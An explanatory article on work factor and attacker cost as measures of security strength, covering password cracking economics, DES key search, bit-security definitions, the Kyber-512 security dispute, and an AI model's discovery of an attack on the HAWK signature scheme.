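# Attacker cost and work factor as measures of security strength

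## What work factor and attacker cost mean

Work factor is the effort needed to defeat a protection mechanism, usually counted in operations or time. Attacker cost is broader and covers everything an adversary must put into reaching a stated goal, including money, time, people, computation, access and risk. Security engineers use both to measure strength, so they can state what it takes to open a lock rather than just call it good. The idea came to computing from physical security, and engineers now apply it to ciphers, software, evaluated products, whole organisations and, more recently, the companies that hold the most capable AI models.

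There are 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible passwords of four lowercase letters. A person who types one guess every five seconds, day and night, needs about 26 days to try them all. A computer that tests a million guesses a second makes the same number of guesses in less than half a second.

Which of the two speeds applies depends mostly on whether the attacker has to go through the login page. NIST, the US standards agency, tells services that follow its guidelines to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts. Against a random four-letter password, 100 guesses succeed about one time in 4,600. Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that anyone can compute from the password but nobody can practically reverse. But a thief who copies the hashes can test guesses on private machines, where no lockout applies. The security firm Hive Systems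 measured 138,675 guesses a second against bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash, on sixteen rented graphics cards (*Are Your Passwords in the Green?*, 2026). At that rate, trying every four-letter password takes a little over three seconds. Karakuzu Aslan, Pünter and Dörr reached 1.6 billion guesses a second against the NT hash, a fast one that Windows uses, on a $199 circuit board (*BF²*, 2026). At that rate, it takes under a thousandth of a second.

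### The 1975 principle and its limit

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the work factor principle, which is to compare the cost of getting around a security mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. They wrote that one might consider a four-letter password adequate if the attacker had to enter each guess at a terminal, but that it would be a minor barrier to an industrial spy or a military opponent with a large computer.

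Saltzer and Schroeder left work factor off their main list of eight design principles. They treated it separately, as a principle from physical security that applied only imperfectly to computers, because the work needed to defeat many computer protections can't be calculated. For example, a machine that runs several people's programs may give each one a fixed stretch of memory. The hardware checks every address a program uses and blocks any outside its stretch. Repeating a blocked attempt never succeeds, however many times a program tries, so there is no average number of attempts to calculate. Attackers can defeat such a mechanism only indirectly, by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a mistake in its implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take.

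A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is working code that abuses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. An N-day is a public vulnerability that the maker has patched, though not every user has installed the patch. Because designers put one defence behind another, attackers often need an exploit chain, which is a sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer. The last layer may protect a mailbox or the weights of a trained AI model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so an attacker who copies them has the model.

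Smith (2012) looked back at the 1975 principles and found that most analysts had come to accept work factor, because experience with other kinds of vulnerability let them apply it more widely. Smith also noted that the resulting calculations often can't be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial and error, but a number of guesses can't be converted into a number of scans. Money is the obvious common unit, and the computer scientist Stuart Schechter tried to use it in his "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system.

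Even a correctly calculated work factor covers only the attack method the analyst considered. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) used a cipher's key length as the measure of its work factor, assuming that no shortcut exists, but warned that cryptographers consider this assumption rash. The work of trying every key is therefore an upper limit on the work an attacker must do. For passwords, the actual work can be far less than the limit. Hive Systems estimates that its fleet would need at most 132 years to crack a random eight-character password with mixed symbols. When its testers tried predictable guesses first, a single card cracked a similar-looking password in about three seconds.

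### What a cost figure has to specify

Two correct estimates of the cost of defeating the same protection can be very different because they rest on different assumptions, the most important of which is the attacker's goal. Someone who wants one particular account, and gets 100 guesses at its random four-letter password, will almost certainly fail. Someone content with any account can make 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts and expect to open about two. For software, the goal might be to crash a program or to take control of the computer it runs on, which can differ enormously in difficulty.

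Trying all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight random lowercase letters against bcrypt takes Hive Systems' fleet a little over two weeks and costs about $3,400 in rent. A single card needs around nine months, but the total rent is about the same. The cost is therefore a measure of the password's strength, while the time also depends on how much hardware the attacker rents. This holds for any search that splits cleanly among machines, but not for work that depends on a few skilled people, because an attacker can't rent more of them the way they can rent more machines.

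The total cost of an attack includes building the capability, while the marginal cost is only what one more use adds, and the two can differ by several orders of magnitude. The classic example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher with a 56-bit key and so 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the digital-rights group budgeted about $210,000 for a machine that tried DES keys until it found the right one, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Once the machine was built, finding another key took a few days of running time. The $210,000 excludes the labour of the volunteers who wrote the control software in four to five weeks. Someone copying the machine would not have to pay the full amount, because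 the group published the design.

Amortized cost spreads the price of equipment over every use, so it falls between total and marginal cost. Blaze and colleagues calculated that $300,000 spent on custom chips would recover a DES key in about three hours, at $38 a key. The $38 assumes that the machine runs continuously for three years and finds roughly 8,000 keys. An attacker who wants to read only one message still has to pay the full $300,000 for the machine.

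The choice of equipment can affect an estimate of attacker cost as much as the choice of accounting method. In June 1997 the director of the FBI asked the deputy director of the National Security Agency, in front of a congressional committee, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to decrypt one message. The answer was "64 bits, 7,000 years." That may well have been right for a Cray. But the EFF machine was designed to find a DES key in 4.5 days on average. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities, so if each key could be tested as quickly, the machine would have taken a little over three years. By the EFF's rule of thumb that twice the money buys twice the speed, a $3 million machine would have taken under three months.

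When every key is equally likely, an attacker finds the right one halfway through the search on average. The chance of success is proportional to the spending, so a tenth of the cost of a full search gives a 10% chance. The DES machine won its public contest in 56 hours because it found the key after trying 24.8% of the possibilities. A defender who plans around the average should expect some attackers to be similarly lucky.

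When people choose the secrets, the average can be worse than useless. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, examined 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou. Some twenty users appeared to have chosen long random strings, and those few accounts alone push the average number of guesses per account to at least 2^106, far beyond any computer. No real attacker would pay that. A real one guesses common passwords and abandons the stubborn accounts, so Bonneau proposed stating the cost at a chosen rate of success. Suppose the attacker tries passwords in order of popularity and gives up after μ guesses, by which point a share λ of accounts has fallen. If p_i is the share of users who chose the i-th most popular password, the expected number of guesses per account is

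(1 − λ) × μ + the sum of i × p_i, for i from 1 to μ.

The attacker makes up to μ guesses on each account, stopping at the i-th if that guess is correct. Bonneau applied such measures to almost 70 million Yahoo passwords and expressed the results in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so 20 bits is about a million. *The science of password guessing* (2012), Bonneau's summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives a range of 15 to 25 bits against an attacker who has the stolen hashes and wants to break into half of the accounts. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows exactly how popular each password is. Real attackers do somewhat worse, but this hardly changes the gap between these results and 2^106.

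A cost figure needs a date, and a reader comparing figures from different dates should check whether other assumptions changed. Hive Systems' estimated time to crack the eight-character mixed password fell from 225 years in 2024 to 164 in 2025 and 132 in 2026. The first drop came from a new model of graphics card. The second came from assuming sixteen of those cards instead of twelve. Each card ran slightly slower than the year before, so cracking the password took fewer years in 2026 but no fewer card-hours. The estimate must also cover the whole period in which the secret matters. Blaze and colleagues contrasted a funds transfer, exposed only briefly, with a product formula that a company may need to protect for decades.

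### Gain and budget

Two separate tests can determine whether the cost of an attack is high enough. The cost passes the gain test if it is more than the attacker would get from the attack, and the budget test if it is more than the attacker can spend.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape (2025)* reduces the gain test to a single condition, that an attack costing C against a target worth V is profitable only if its chance of success is greater than C/V. If a break-in costs $20,000 and the prize is $100,000, the attacker needs better than a one-in-five chance. The model assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, which is often false. A stolen mailbox may sell for a dollar but cost its owner much more, so a defender who uses the possible loss as V can get the wrong answer.

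Most attackers also have more than one victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits (2025)* defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. An exploit that costs $100,000 to develop and earns $500 a victim loses money on 100 victims and makes $400,000 on 1,000. The difference between total and marginal cost matters here, because a development cost high enough to protect an obscure program may not protect a popular one.

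Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, applied the gain test to each guess. Their attacker continues as long as the expected value of the next guess exceeds the cost of computing one more hash. That expected value is the value of the password multiplied by the chance that the next guess is right, given that all earlier ones were wrong. They cite black-market prices of $4 to $30 for a hacked password, and $0.70 to $1.20 for Yahoo accounts. At Hive's speed and rental price, a million bcrypt guesses cost less than two cents. So a typical human-chosen password easily fails the gain test, and they predicted that a rational attacker would crack at least 51% of the Yahoo passwords. They proposed making each guess more expensive by using hash functions that need a lot of memory as well as computation.

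A random eight-letter password hashed with bcrypt costs up to $3,400 to recover and sells for about a dollar. It therefore passes the gain test by a factor of thousands, but it fails the budget test against any attacker who has $3,400.

A message can also fail the gain test but pass the budget test. Suppose a criminal group in 1996 has $10,000 to spend and has intercepted a DES message that is worth $1 million if the group can read it within a month. On the figures from Blaze and colleagues, a $300,000 machine would find the key the same day. The message fails the gain test because it is worth more than three times the cost of the machine. But $10,000 would buy only off-the-shelf programmable chips, which would take a year and a half, so the message passes the budget test against this group.

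Passing only one of the two tests gives limited assurance. A group that lacks the money for a profitable attack can look for a partner who has it, and rental markets have lowered the sum it needs up front. Hive's fleet, for example, costs $8.54 an hour. A pass on the gain test alone is reliable only if the defender has guessed the attacker's motive correctly. A mailbox worth a dollar in bulk may be worth far more to a blackmailer, or to an intelligence service interested in its owner.

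*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security (2026)* analyses a defender who can pay to find vulnerabilities before the attacker does. When this work is cheap enough, the defender's best choice is full deterrence, which means buying enough protection to make attacks unprofitable. At intermediate prices, the best choice is to buy some protection even though attacks remain profitable. When the work is expensive, it is to add no protection and accept the risk. Deterrence is easier to justify when the attacker's search costs more, and harder to justify when the target is more valuable.

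The budget test depends on who the attacker is, which is why the research organisation RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For the most capable attackers, even very large sums no longer look like deterrents. Blaze and colleagues considered a $300 million machine that would recover a DES key every 12 seconds. They thought it hard to justify for a single target but entirely appropriate against a cipher used worldwide. They also pointed out that it would have cost less than the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage one Russian submarine.

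## Calculating bits of security for a cipher or key

Work factor is easiest to calculate for ciphers and keys, because the best known attack is usually a fixed procedure whose steps anyone can count. Cryptographers first define the attacker's task precisely as a game, such as "given some messages and their encrypted versions, find the key". For each attack, they then count the operations T and work out the probability ε that it wins the game. The attack's score is log2(T/ε), and the number of bits of security is the lowest score of any known attack.

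An ideal cipher with an n-bit key shows why the formula makes sense. *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (Lee, 2024) describes the two extreme attacks on it. Trying every key takes 2^n operations and always works, while guessing a single key takes one operation and works with probability 1/2^n. The formula gives n bits for both. An attacker whose method works one time in a thousand can run it about a thousand times and expect to succeed, so success takes roughly T/ε operations. A key search's chance of success is proportional to the number of keys tried, so searching half the keys also gives n bits.

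This calculation assumes that attackers can tell when they have won. An attacker searching for a key can tell, because the right key decrypts the message into readable text. In other games the attacker gets no such confirmation, so the formula has to change.

### Attacks that only tell two things apart

The output of a good cipher should look random. To test this, cryptographers use a distinguishing game, in which a referee secretly flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker real cipher output or random bits. The attacker has to say which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's success by the advantage δ, the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one.

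Suppose a method is right 51% of the time, so that δ is 0.02. The attacker doesn't learn which answers were right, so the only way to become confident is to ask the referee for more samples from the same source, run the method on each and take the majority answer. After N runs, right answers lead wrong ones by about 0.02 × N, but chance alone produces a lead of about √N either way. The real lead becomes distinguishable from chance when N reaches about 1/δ², or 2,500 here. At T work per run, the total work is about T/δ², and the score is log2(T/δ²).

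Cryptographers who used T/δ ran into paradoxes. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. For any generator with a 128-bit seed, there is a very fast test that distinguishes its output from random bits with an advantage of about 2^-64. By the T/δ rule, no such generator can have much more than 64 bits of security, even if finding its seed takes 2^128 trials. The T/δ² rule gives about 128 bits, as one would expect.

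But squaring the advantage is not always right either. In 2018 Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a definition that also lets the attacker answer "don't know". If c is the probability of a right answer and w the probability of a wrong one, they define the advantage as

(c − w)² / (c + w)

and the bits of security as log2 of T divided by this quantity. For an attacker who always answers, c + w is 1 and the formula gives δ². For one who seldom answers but is never wrong, w is 0 and it gives simply c. Consider an attacker who tries one AES-128 key. If the key fits the data, the attacker is practically certain that the output is real, and otherwise says "don't know". The advantage is about 2^-128, so the attack scores about 128 bits, as it should. If the rules forced the same attacker to guess whenever the key didn't fit, the advantage would fall to about 2^-256 and the attack would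 look vastly harder than it is.

Bit security has competing definitions. Watanabe and Yasunaga count the work needed to repeat an attack until its answer is right at least 99% of the time. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, proved that for distinguishing games this definition is equivalent to the 2018 one. Lee measures the work an attacker must do before an observer who sees only wins and losses could tell the attacker from someone who learns nothing during the game. Lee objects that the two earlier definitions leave out some basic games, such as forging a digital signature. The disagreement has little effect on everyday calculations, which use T/ε for finding a secret and T/δ² for an attack that always gives a yes-or-no answer.

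### A cipher, a hash and an RSA key

AES has versions with 128-bit, 192-bit and 256-bit keys. No known attack on AES-128 does meaningfully better than trying keys one by one. AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, so it has 128 bits of security, measured in key trials.

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a given n-bit output takes about 2^n attempts. Finding a collision, meaning any two different inputs with the same output, is easier. An attacker who hashes q inputs can compare about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so a match becomes likely when q is around 2^(n/2). This is called the birthday attack, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. SHA-256 has a 256-bit output, so it has only 128 bits of security against collisions.

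Bits of security are the lowest score over all attacks, which matters for the birthday attack because its score is higher if the attacker stops early. An attacker who stops after 2^100 hashes has a success probability of about 2^-57, which scores 157 bits. Stopping a key search early leaves its score about the same.

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can compute the private key. The best known method for large numbers is the number field sieve. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, quote the usual estimate of its running time, due to Bellare and Rogaway:

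C × exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor and C is a constant that the estimate leaves open. With C set to 1, this comes to about 2^87 operations for a 1024-bit number, 2^117 for 2048 bits and 2^139 for 3072 bits. Doubling the length of an AES key doubles its bits of security, but doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits adds only about 30. That is why RSA keys have to be so long.

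The formula needs calibrating before use. NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security. Choosing C to match this rating gives about 134, 198 and 264 bits of security for keys of 3072, 7680 and 15360 bits. NIST rates these keys at 128, 192 and 256, the strengths of the three AES versions.

The table gives the main equivalences from the draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, published for comment in December 2025. Each row lists options that NIST considers about equally strong against ordinary computers.

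| Bits of security | Block cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | Hash, against collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Triple DES, two keys | 1024 | 160–223 | SHA-1 |
| 112 | Triple DES, three keys | 2048 | 224–255 | SHA-224 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3072 | 256–383 | SHA-256 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7680 | 384–511 | SHA-384 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15360 | 512 or more | SHA-512 |

Triple DES applies DES three times. With three different keys it uses 168 bits of key, but an attack faster than trying every key reduces its strength to 112 bits. Elliptic-curve systems, which do the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys, have a strength of about half their key length, because the best general attack on them takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys.

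A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with relatively little effort, which makes the table misleading for data that has to stay secret for decades. For newer algorithms, NIST therefore uses five categories, each defined by a reference attack. Breaking a category 1 algorithm must be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key. Categories 3 and 5 use AES-192 and AES-256, respectively. For categories 2 and 4, the reference attack is finding a collision in a 256-bit and a 384-bit hash, respectively. NIST now writes that quantum computing and advances in conventional attacks have called into question whether one number can express the strength of different types of algorithm.

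### The weakest component

Real systems combine several algorithms, and the weakest one sets the strength of the whole. Suppose two computers use ML-KEM-512, a category 1 algorithm for agreeing on keys, to set up a 256-bit AES key. Attacking ML-KEM-512 is easier than searching for the AES key, so NIST credits the data with at most 128 bits of security. The same limit applies when someone stores a 256-bit key by encrypting it with AES-128, or signs with a signature algorithm of 256-bit strength after hashing the message with SHA-256.

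The rule also applies to how the key was generated. A 256-bit key from a random number generator that supports only 128 bits of security is a 128-bit key in practice. An AES-256 key derived from a typical human-chosen password is far weaker, since Bonneau estimated the strength of Yahoo passwords at 15 to 25 bits.

### What counts as an operation

Earlier editions of NIST's guidance defined s bits of security as 2^s "operations of some kind". This vagueness matters little when comparing two ciphers by key trials, but a great deal when comparing attacks that work in completely different ways, because testing an AES key, hashing a message and looking up a number in a huge memory take different amounts of work.

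One solution is to count operations on single bits. Bernstein and Chou's *CryptAttackTester* (2023) presents software that requires an analyst to define the attack, the cost of each step, and the predicted total cost and success probability in code. The software then runs the attack on small versions of the problem and checks the predictions. In their model, combining two bits into one counts as one operation, as does flipping a bit, and copying bits is not counted. They found that the median search for an AES-128 key takes fewer than 2^141.89 bit operations. The median search covers half of the keys, or 2^127, so each key takes about 30,000 bit operations. AES-128 therefore has 128 bits of security measured in key trials and about 142 measured in bit operations.

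NIST had estimated 2^143 for the same attack, which Bernstein and Chou call a noticeable overestimate. Part of the difference may come from convention. A median search succeeds half the time, so T/ε for their attack is 2^142.89, which is almost exactly NIST's figure if NIST meant a search of every key. The factor of two matters because NIST used 2^143 as a pass mark for new algorithms, some of which came very close to it.

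Errors in such calculations are common enough to justify the software. A 2019 analysis of a quantum attack on a lattice problem put the size at which the attack would overtake a standard method at about 6,000. Two years later, a revision lowered this to 2,000 because other researchers had found a sign error.

Even an exact operation count can mislead if the cost model is unrealistic. Many analysts count a read from memory of any size as one operation, but fetching data from further away takes more time and energy. In *Reducing "gate" counts for Kyber-512* (2023), Bernstein reports that he and Chou exploited this assumption to cut the operation count for a central attack on Kyber-512 by almost 10 bits. The change would not make the attack easier to run on a real machine.

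### The dispute over Kyber-512

In 2022, NIST chose Kyber, now called ML-KEM, to replace RSA and elliptic curves because it should withstand quantum computers. NIST placed the smallest version, Kyber-512, in category 1, meaning it should be at least as hard to break as AES-128. The best known attacks search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use sieving, which keeps an enormous list of vectors and repeatedly combines pairs of them to make shorter ones. The list is so long that fetching the vectors may take far more work than computing with them.

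In November 2022 Moody wrote on NIST's mailing list, in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, that Kyber-512 might be a few bits weaker than AES-128 if one counted only computation, but that memory access made up the difference. Ray Perlner, also of NIST, gave the reasoning a week later. A report by a group called MATZOV had put the best attack at 2^137 bit operations, 6 bits short of the 143 for AES-128. Estimates by two teams behind rival algorithms suggested that memory access added roughly 20 to 40 bits, for a total of 157 to 177.

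Perlner also considered the most pessimistic assumptions about improvements to the attack, which would cut the low estimate by 16 bits to 141, just under the threshold. But about 5 of the bits MATZOV had saved came from faster computation, which would not help an attacker who was mostly waiting for memory. Perlner concluded that a lot would have to go wrong at once for Kyber-512 to fall below the threshold.

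Bernstein (2023), a designer of the rival algorithm NTRU Prime, replied in a blog post that NIST had multiplied two costs that it should have added. Adding 40 to an exponent means multiplying by 2^40. To show the mistake, Bernstein invented an attack with 2^95 rounds, each needing 2^25 bit operations of computation and memory access worth another 2^35. The correct total is

2^95 × (2^25 + 2^35) ≈ 2^130.

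Multiplying the two costs instead gives 2^(95 + 25 + 35) = 2^155, which makes the attack look much harder than breaking AES-128 when it is easier.

The real numbers, which Bernstein (2023) gave in *Kyber security level?*, refer to the attacks known in 2020. The Kyber team estimated 2^118 rounds and 2^151 bit operations in total, or about 2^33 per round. Scaling down NTRU Prime's memory estimate gives a total of about 2^154 for memory access, or 2^36 per round. Bernstein's sum is therefore

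2^118 × (2^33 + 2^36) ≈ 2^154,

while adding 40 bits to the Kyber team's total gives 2^191. Bernstein thought that 154 left little margin over 143, given how uncertain the analysis was and that attacks had improved since.

The figure of 2^36 depends on an estimate of the cost of memory access. The NTRU Prime team used energy figures from Intel to estimate that one access to a memory of N bits costs as much as √N/2^5 bit operations, as Bernstein explained in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022). By that estimate, 2^36 corresponds to a memory of 2^82 bits, or roughly 600 billion terabytes. The "40 bits" came from the same document, as the gap between the number of rounds and the cost of memory for a slightly larger problem. NIST added them to a count that already included the computation in each round.

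NIST replied that 151 and 154 are not comparable because the 154 leaves out several factors that the 151 includes, such as the number of times the attacker has to run the whole sieve. Those factors increase memory accesses as much as computation, so they should multiply the memory cost too. Perlner argued that the fair comparison was between 154 and 118, a gap of 36 bits, or "about 40". The cryptographer Chris Peikert agreed with NIST. He pointed out that if an algorithm works on 2^9 bits and each costs 2^6 to fetch, the fetching costs 2^15, so anyone who underestimates the number of bits will underestimate the memory cost by the same factor.

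The disagreement is over what the 33 bits between 118 and 151 consist of. If all of them are computation inside a round, Bernstein's 2^154 is right, but if 10 of them represent extra memory accesses, the total rises to 2^164. Oscar Smith, another participant in the discussion, asked both sides for the number of rounds and the cost of computation and memory in each. Peikert found NIST's conclusion plausible but had not seen a detailed calculation either, and NIST had already announced that it would stop taking part.

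Bernstein is right about the arithmetic, and NIST never showed that the full 40 bits should be added to 137. But NIST needed only 6 of them to reach the 2^143 mark. Bernstein's own total of 2^154 is above the mark, though it predates the MATZOV report, which took 14 bits off the operation count. If the 9 bits that did not come from faster computation also reduced memory accesses, the total would be about 2^145. That is only 2 bits above the mark, and the Kyber team's own uncertainty was up to 16 bits in either direction. In *Structure of memory access in sieving* (2023), Bernstein also pointed to new work suggesting that an attacker could organise the list so that fetching takes less work.

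John Mattsson of Ericsson argued that none of this mattered in practice, because an attack would need an impossible amount of memory either way. He added that Kyber-512's short keys leave more room in a single network packet. These are good reasons to use Kyber-512, but they don't show that its category is correct. The 2025 draft still lists Kyber-512 in category 1, although Moody had recommended the category 3 version as the default.

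### Attacks that nobody can find

A different problem with the standard definition of security is that it covers algorithms nobody knows how to write down. Under this definition, a system has 128 bits of security if no algorithm, known or unknown, breaks it in fewer than about 2^128 operations. SHA-256 has far more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, and so must a very short program that prints one, although nobody has that program. Under a literal reading, SHA-256 therefore has almost no security against collisions.

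Bernstein and Lange showed that the same problem affects AES-128, RSA-3072 and a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. One of their example attacks encrypts two fixed blocks with AES, hashes the result with MD5 and outputs the first bit of the hash. This takes almost no work, and its advantage in telling AES from a random function is almost certainly above 2^-80. Under the T/δ² rule this attack is harmless, since it scores about 160 bits. They then added an extra string to the hash input. Some strings give a greater advantage than others, and an attacker who already had the best ones would benefit without having to search for them.

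Using such precomputed help, they gave strong evidence that attacks with a high chance of success exist for all these systems and run in much less than 2^128 time. The exponent falls by a factor of about 1.5 for elliptic curves, which would turn 128 bits into about 85, but only by a factor of 1.16 for RSA. These attacks don't threaten users, because finding them would take more work than breaking the systems in the ordinary way. They do matter to theorists, because many proofs that a protocol is secure assume that no fast attack on AES exists, and that assumption is false under the standard definition.

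Bernstein and Lange considered four repairs and recommended two. One is to measure cost as chip area multiplied by running time, so that the cost of an attack with a huge table includes the chip area that holds the table for as long as the attack runs. The other is to require that someone could actually construct the attack. They advised against merely counting bit operations instead, and against requiring a single algorithm that works for every key size, which can still have a ready-made answer built in for the one size that people use.

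### Many keys at once

A bit count normally describes an attack on one key, but an attacker may have millions of targets. Suppose a thousand organisations encrypt the same known block of text with DES, each using a different key. The EFF's machine needed 4.5 days on average to find one key, so it could try every possible key in about nine days. If it compared each result with all thousand encrypted blocks, it would find all thousand keys in the same nine days, an average of about 13 minutes per key.

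AES-128 has the same weakness in principle. With 2^40 targets (about a trillion), a full search takes 2^128 trials, or 2^88 per key, and the attacker can expect to find the first key after about 2^88 trials. Designers can prevent this by mixing a different random value into each encryption, so that a trial against one target is useless against the others. Password systems do the same with a random "salt" for each account.

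The saving is even larger when most of the work is the same for every target. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two computers use a large public prime number to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Hundreds of thousands of servers used to share a few standard 1024-bit primes. In 2015 researchers estimated that an attacker could do a single computation for such a prime, at a cost of a few hundred million dollars, and then break individual connections cheaply. If the computation cost $300 million and the attacker then read 10 million connections, each would cost about $30 plus a small amount for extra computing.

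Bit counts such as those in NIST's table measure the work needed for the first break, so it is a mistake to compare them with the value of one user's data. If a server generates its own 1024-bit prime, an attacker cannot spread the cost of breaking it over other servers' traffic, but a state could still afford the attack. With a 2048-bit prime, even the first break is infeasible, so the cost per connection no longer matters.

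### From bits to money

To convert a bit count into money, an analyst needs to know what a bit operation costs on the best available hardware. Bitcoin miners are a useful reference because they run chips that only compute hashes. Bernstein estimates that they performed about 2^111 bit operations in 2022. If they used 100 terawatt-hours of electricity that year and paid five cents per kilowatt-hour, those operations cost $5 billion in electricity, not counting the chips.

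A median search for an AES-128 key takes 2^141.89 bit operations, which is 2^30.89 times as many as the Bitcoin network performs in a year. If chips were as efficient at AES as miners are at Bitcoin, the search would use about $10 quintillion of electricity, equal to 100,000 years of world economic output at $100 trillion a year. With as much hardware as the whole Bitcoin network, it would take two billion years. An attacker who ran that hardware for one year would spend $5 billion on electricity and have a one-in-four-billion chance of finding the key.

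If each trial costs the same, an average search for a 112-bit key costs about $150 trillion and one for an 80-bit key about $35,000. This is why NIST no longer accepts 80-bit strength for protecting government data. For Kyber-512, even the estimate of 2^137, which treats memory as free, gives a cost of more than $300 quadrillion.

These prices exclude chip design and manufacturing and rest on rough assumptions about electricity, but a tenfold error in the price changes the result by only about 3.3 bits. In the Kyber-512 dispute, the choice between adding and multiplying changed the total by 37 bits, a factor of more than 100 billion.

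## When a new attack lowers the cryptographic figure

A bit count measures the work required by the best attack known today. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of work for breaking AES, RSA or any other cipher in everyday use, so a better attack can lower the figure at any time. Years without a better attack make the figure more believable but don't raise it.

Reducing the work factor by a few dozen bits can make an unaffordable attack cheap. An average 112-bit key search costs $150 trillion. An attack that saved 10 bits would cut that to about $150 billion, and one that saved 26 bits would cut it to about $2 million. In July 2026, researchers announced that an AI model had found an attack that saved 26 bits.

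### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a NIST selection process. The owner of a private key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A HAWK public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and an attacker who undoes the disguise can forge the owner's signatures.

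Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a way of moving its points that leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way. Using the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38.

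HAWK-256 is a small version that serves as a target for cryptanalysts. The sizes proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). However, the cryptographer Matthew Green estimated on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that HAWK had lost roughly half its bits of security. Doubling the key size would restore them but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

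Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's model prices. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the key idea work after another had dismissed it too early. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. A separate team attacked HAWK by a different route with GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

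### What one operation hid

Anthropic's post gives the figure of 2^38 without a unit, but the attack's running time makes it possible to work one out. The reported run took 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 processor cores. That is 13,320 seconds on each core, or about 1.28 million core-seconds in total. If each core ran at 3 billion cycles a second, the attack used

13,320 × 96 × 3 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^15 cycles ≈ 2^52.

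Dividing by 2^38 gives about 14,000 cycles per operation. The true number could easily be half or double this, because the clock speed is assumed and a single run can finish sooner or later than average.

An analyst who counted each operation as one processor cycle would have predicted that a single core could find the key in about 92 seconds. The run used 355 core-hours, so that choice of unit alone would have made the estimate nearly 14 bits too low.

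At five cents per core-hour, those 355 core-hours cost about $18. If the older attack's operations were just as slow, all 2^64 would have cost $1.2 billion and taken the same machine 28,000 years. The marginal cost of breaking a HAWK-256 key therefore fell from about $1.2 billion to $18. The total cost of breaking the first key fell to about $100,000, nearly all of it spent on finding the method. Anthropic then published demonstration code, so later attackers would not have to pay for the research.

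### Constant savings, smaller exponents and total breaks

Anthropic's second result, on AES, sounds more alarming than the first but matters much less. AES-128 encrypts a block of data by applying the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Cryptanalysts routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Mythos made the best attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which lowers its work factor by about 8 to 10 bits.

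The attack stores precomputed results in a huge table and looks for matches. At one stage, the earlier version had to look up each of 256 possible values. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further optimisations recovered some of the lost time.

The new attack is still impractical. Green says it requires 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker must first persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. At 100 gigabytes a second, that encryption would take about 200 trillion years. The older attack needed the same 2^105 blocks, so the total work is about the same before and after the improvement if the victim's encryptions are counted.

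An attack that saves 10 bits divides the work by 2^10, whether the best attack previously took 2^60 operations or 2^120. An attack that halves the exponent removes more bits from stronger schemes, taking 32 from a scheme with 64-bit security and 64 from one with 128-bit security.

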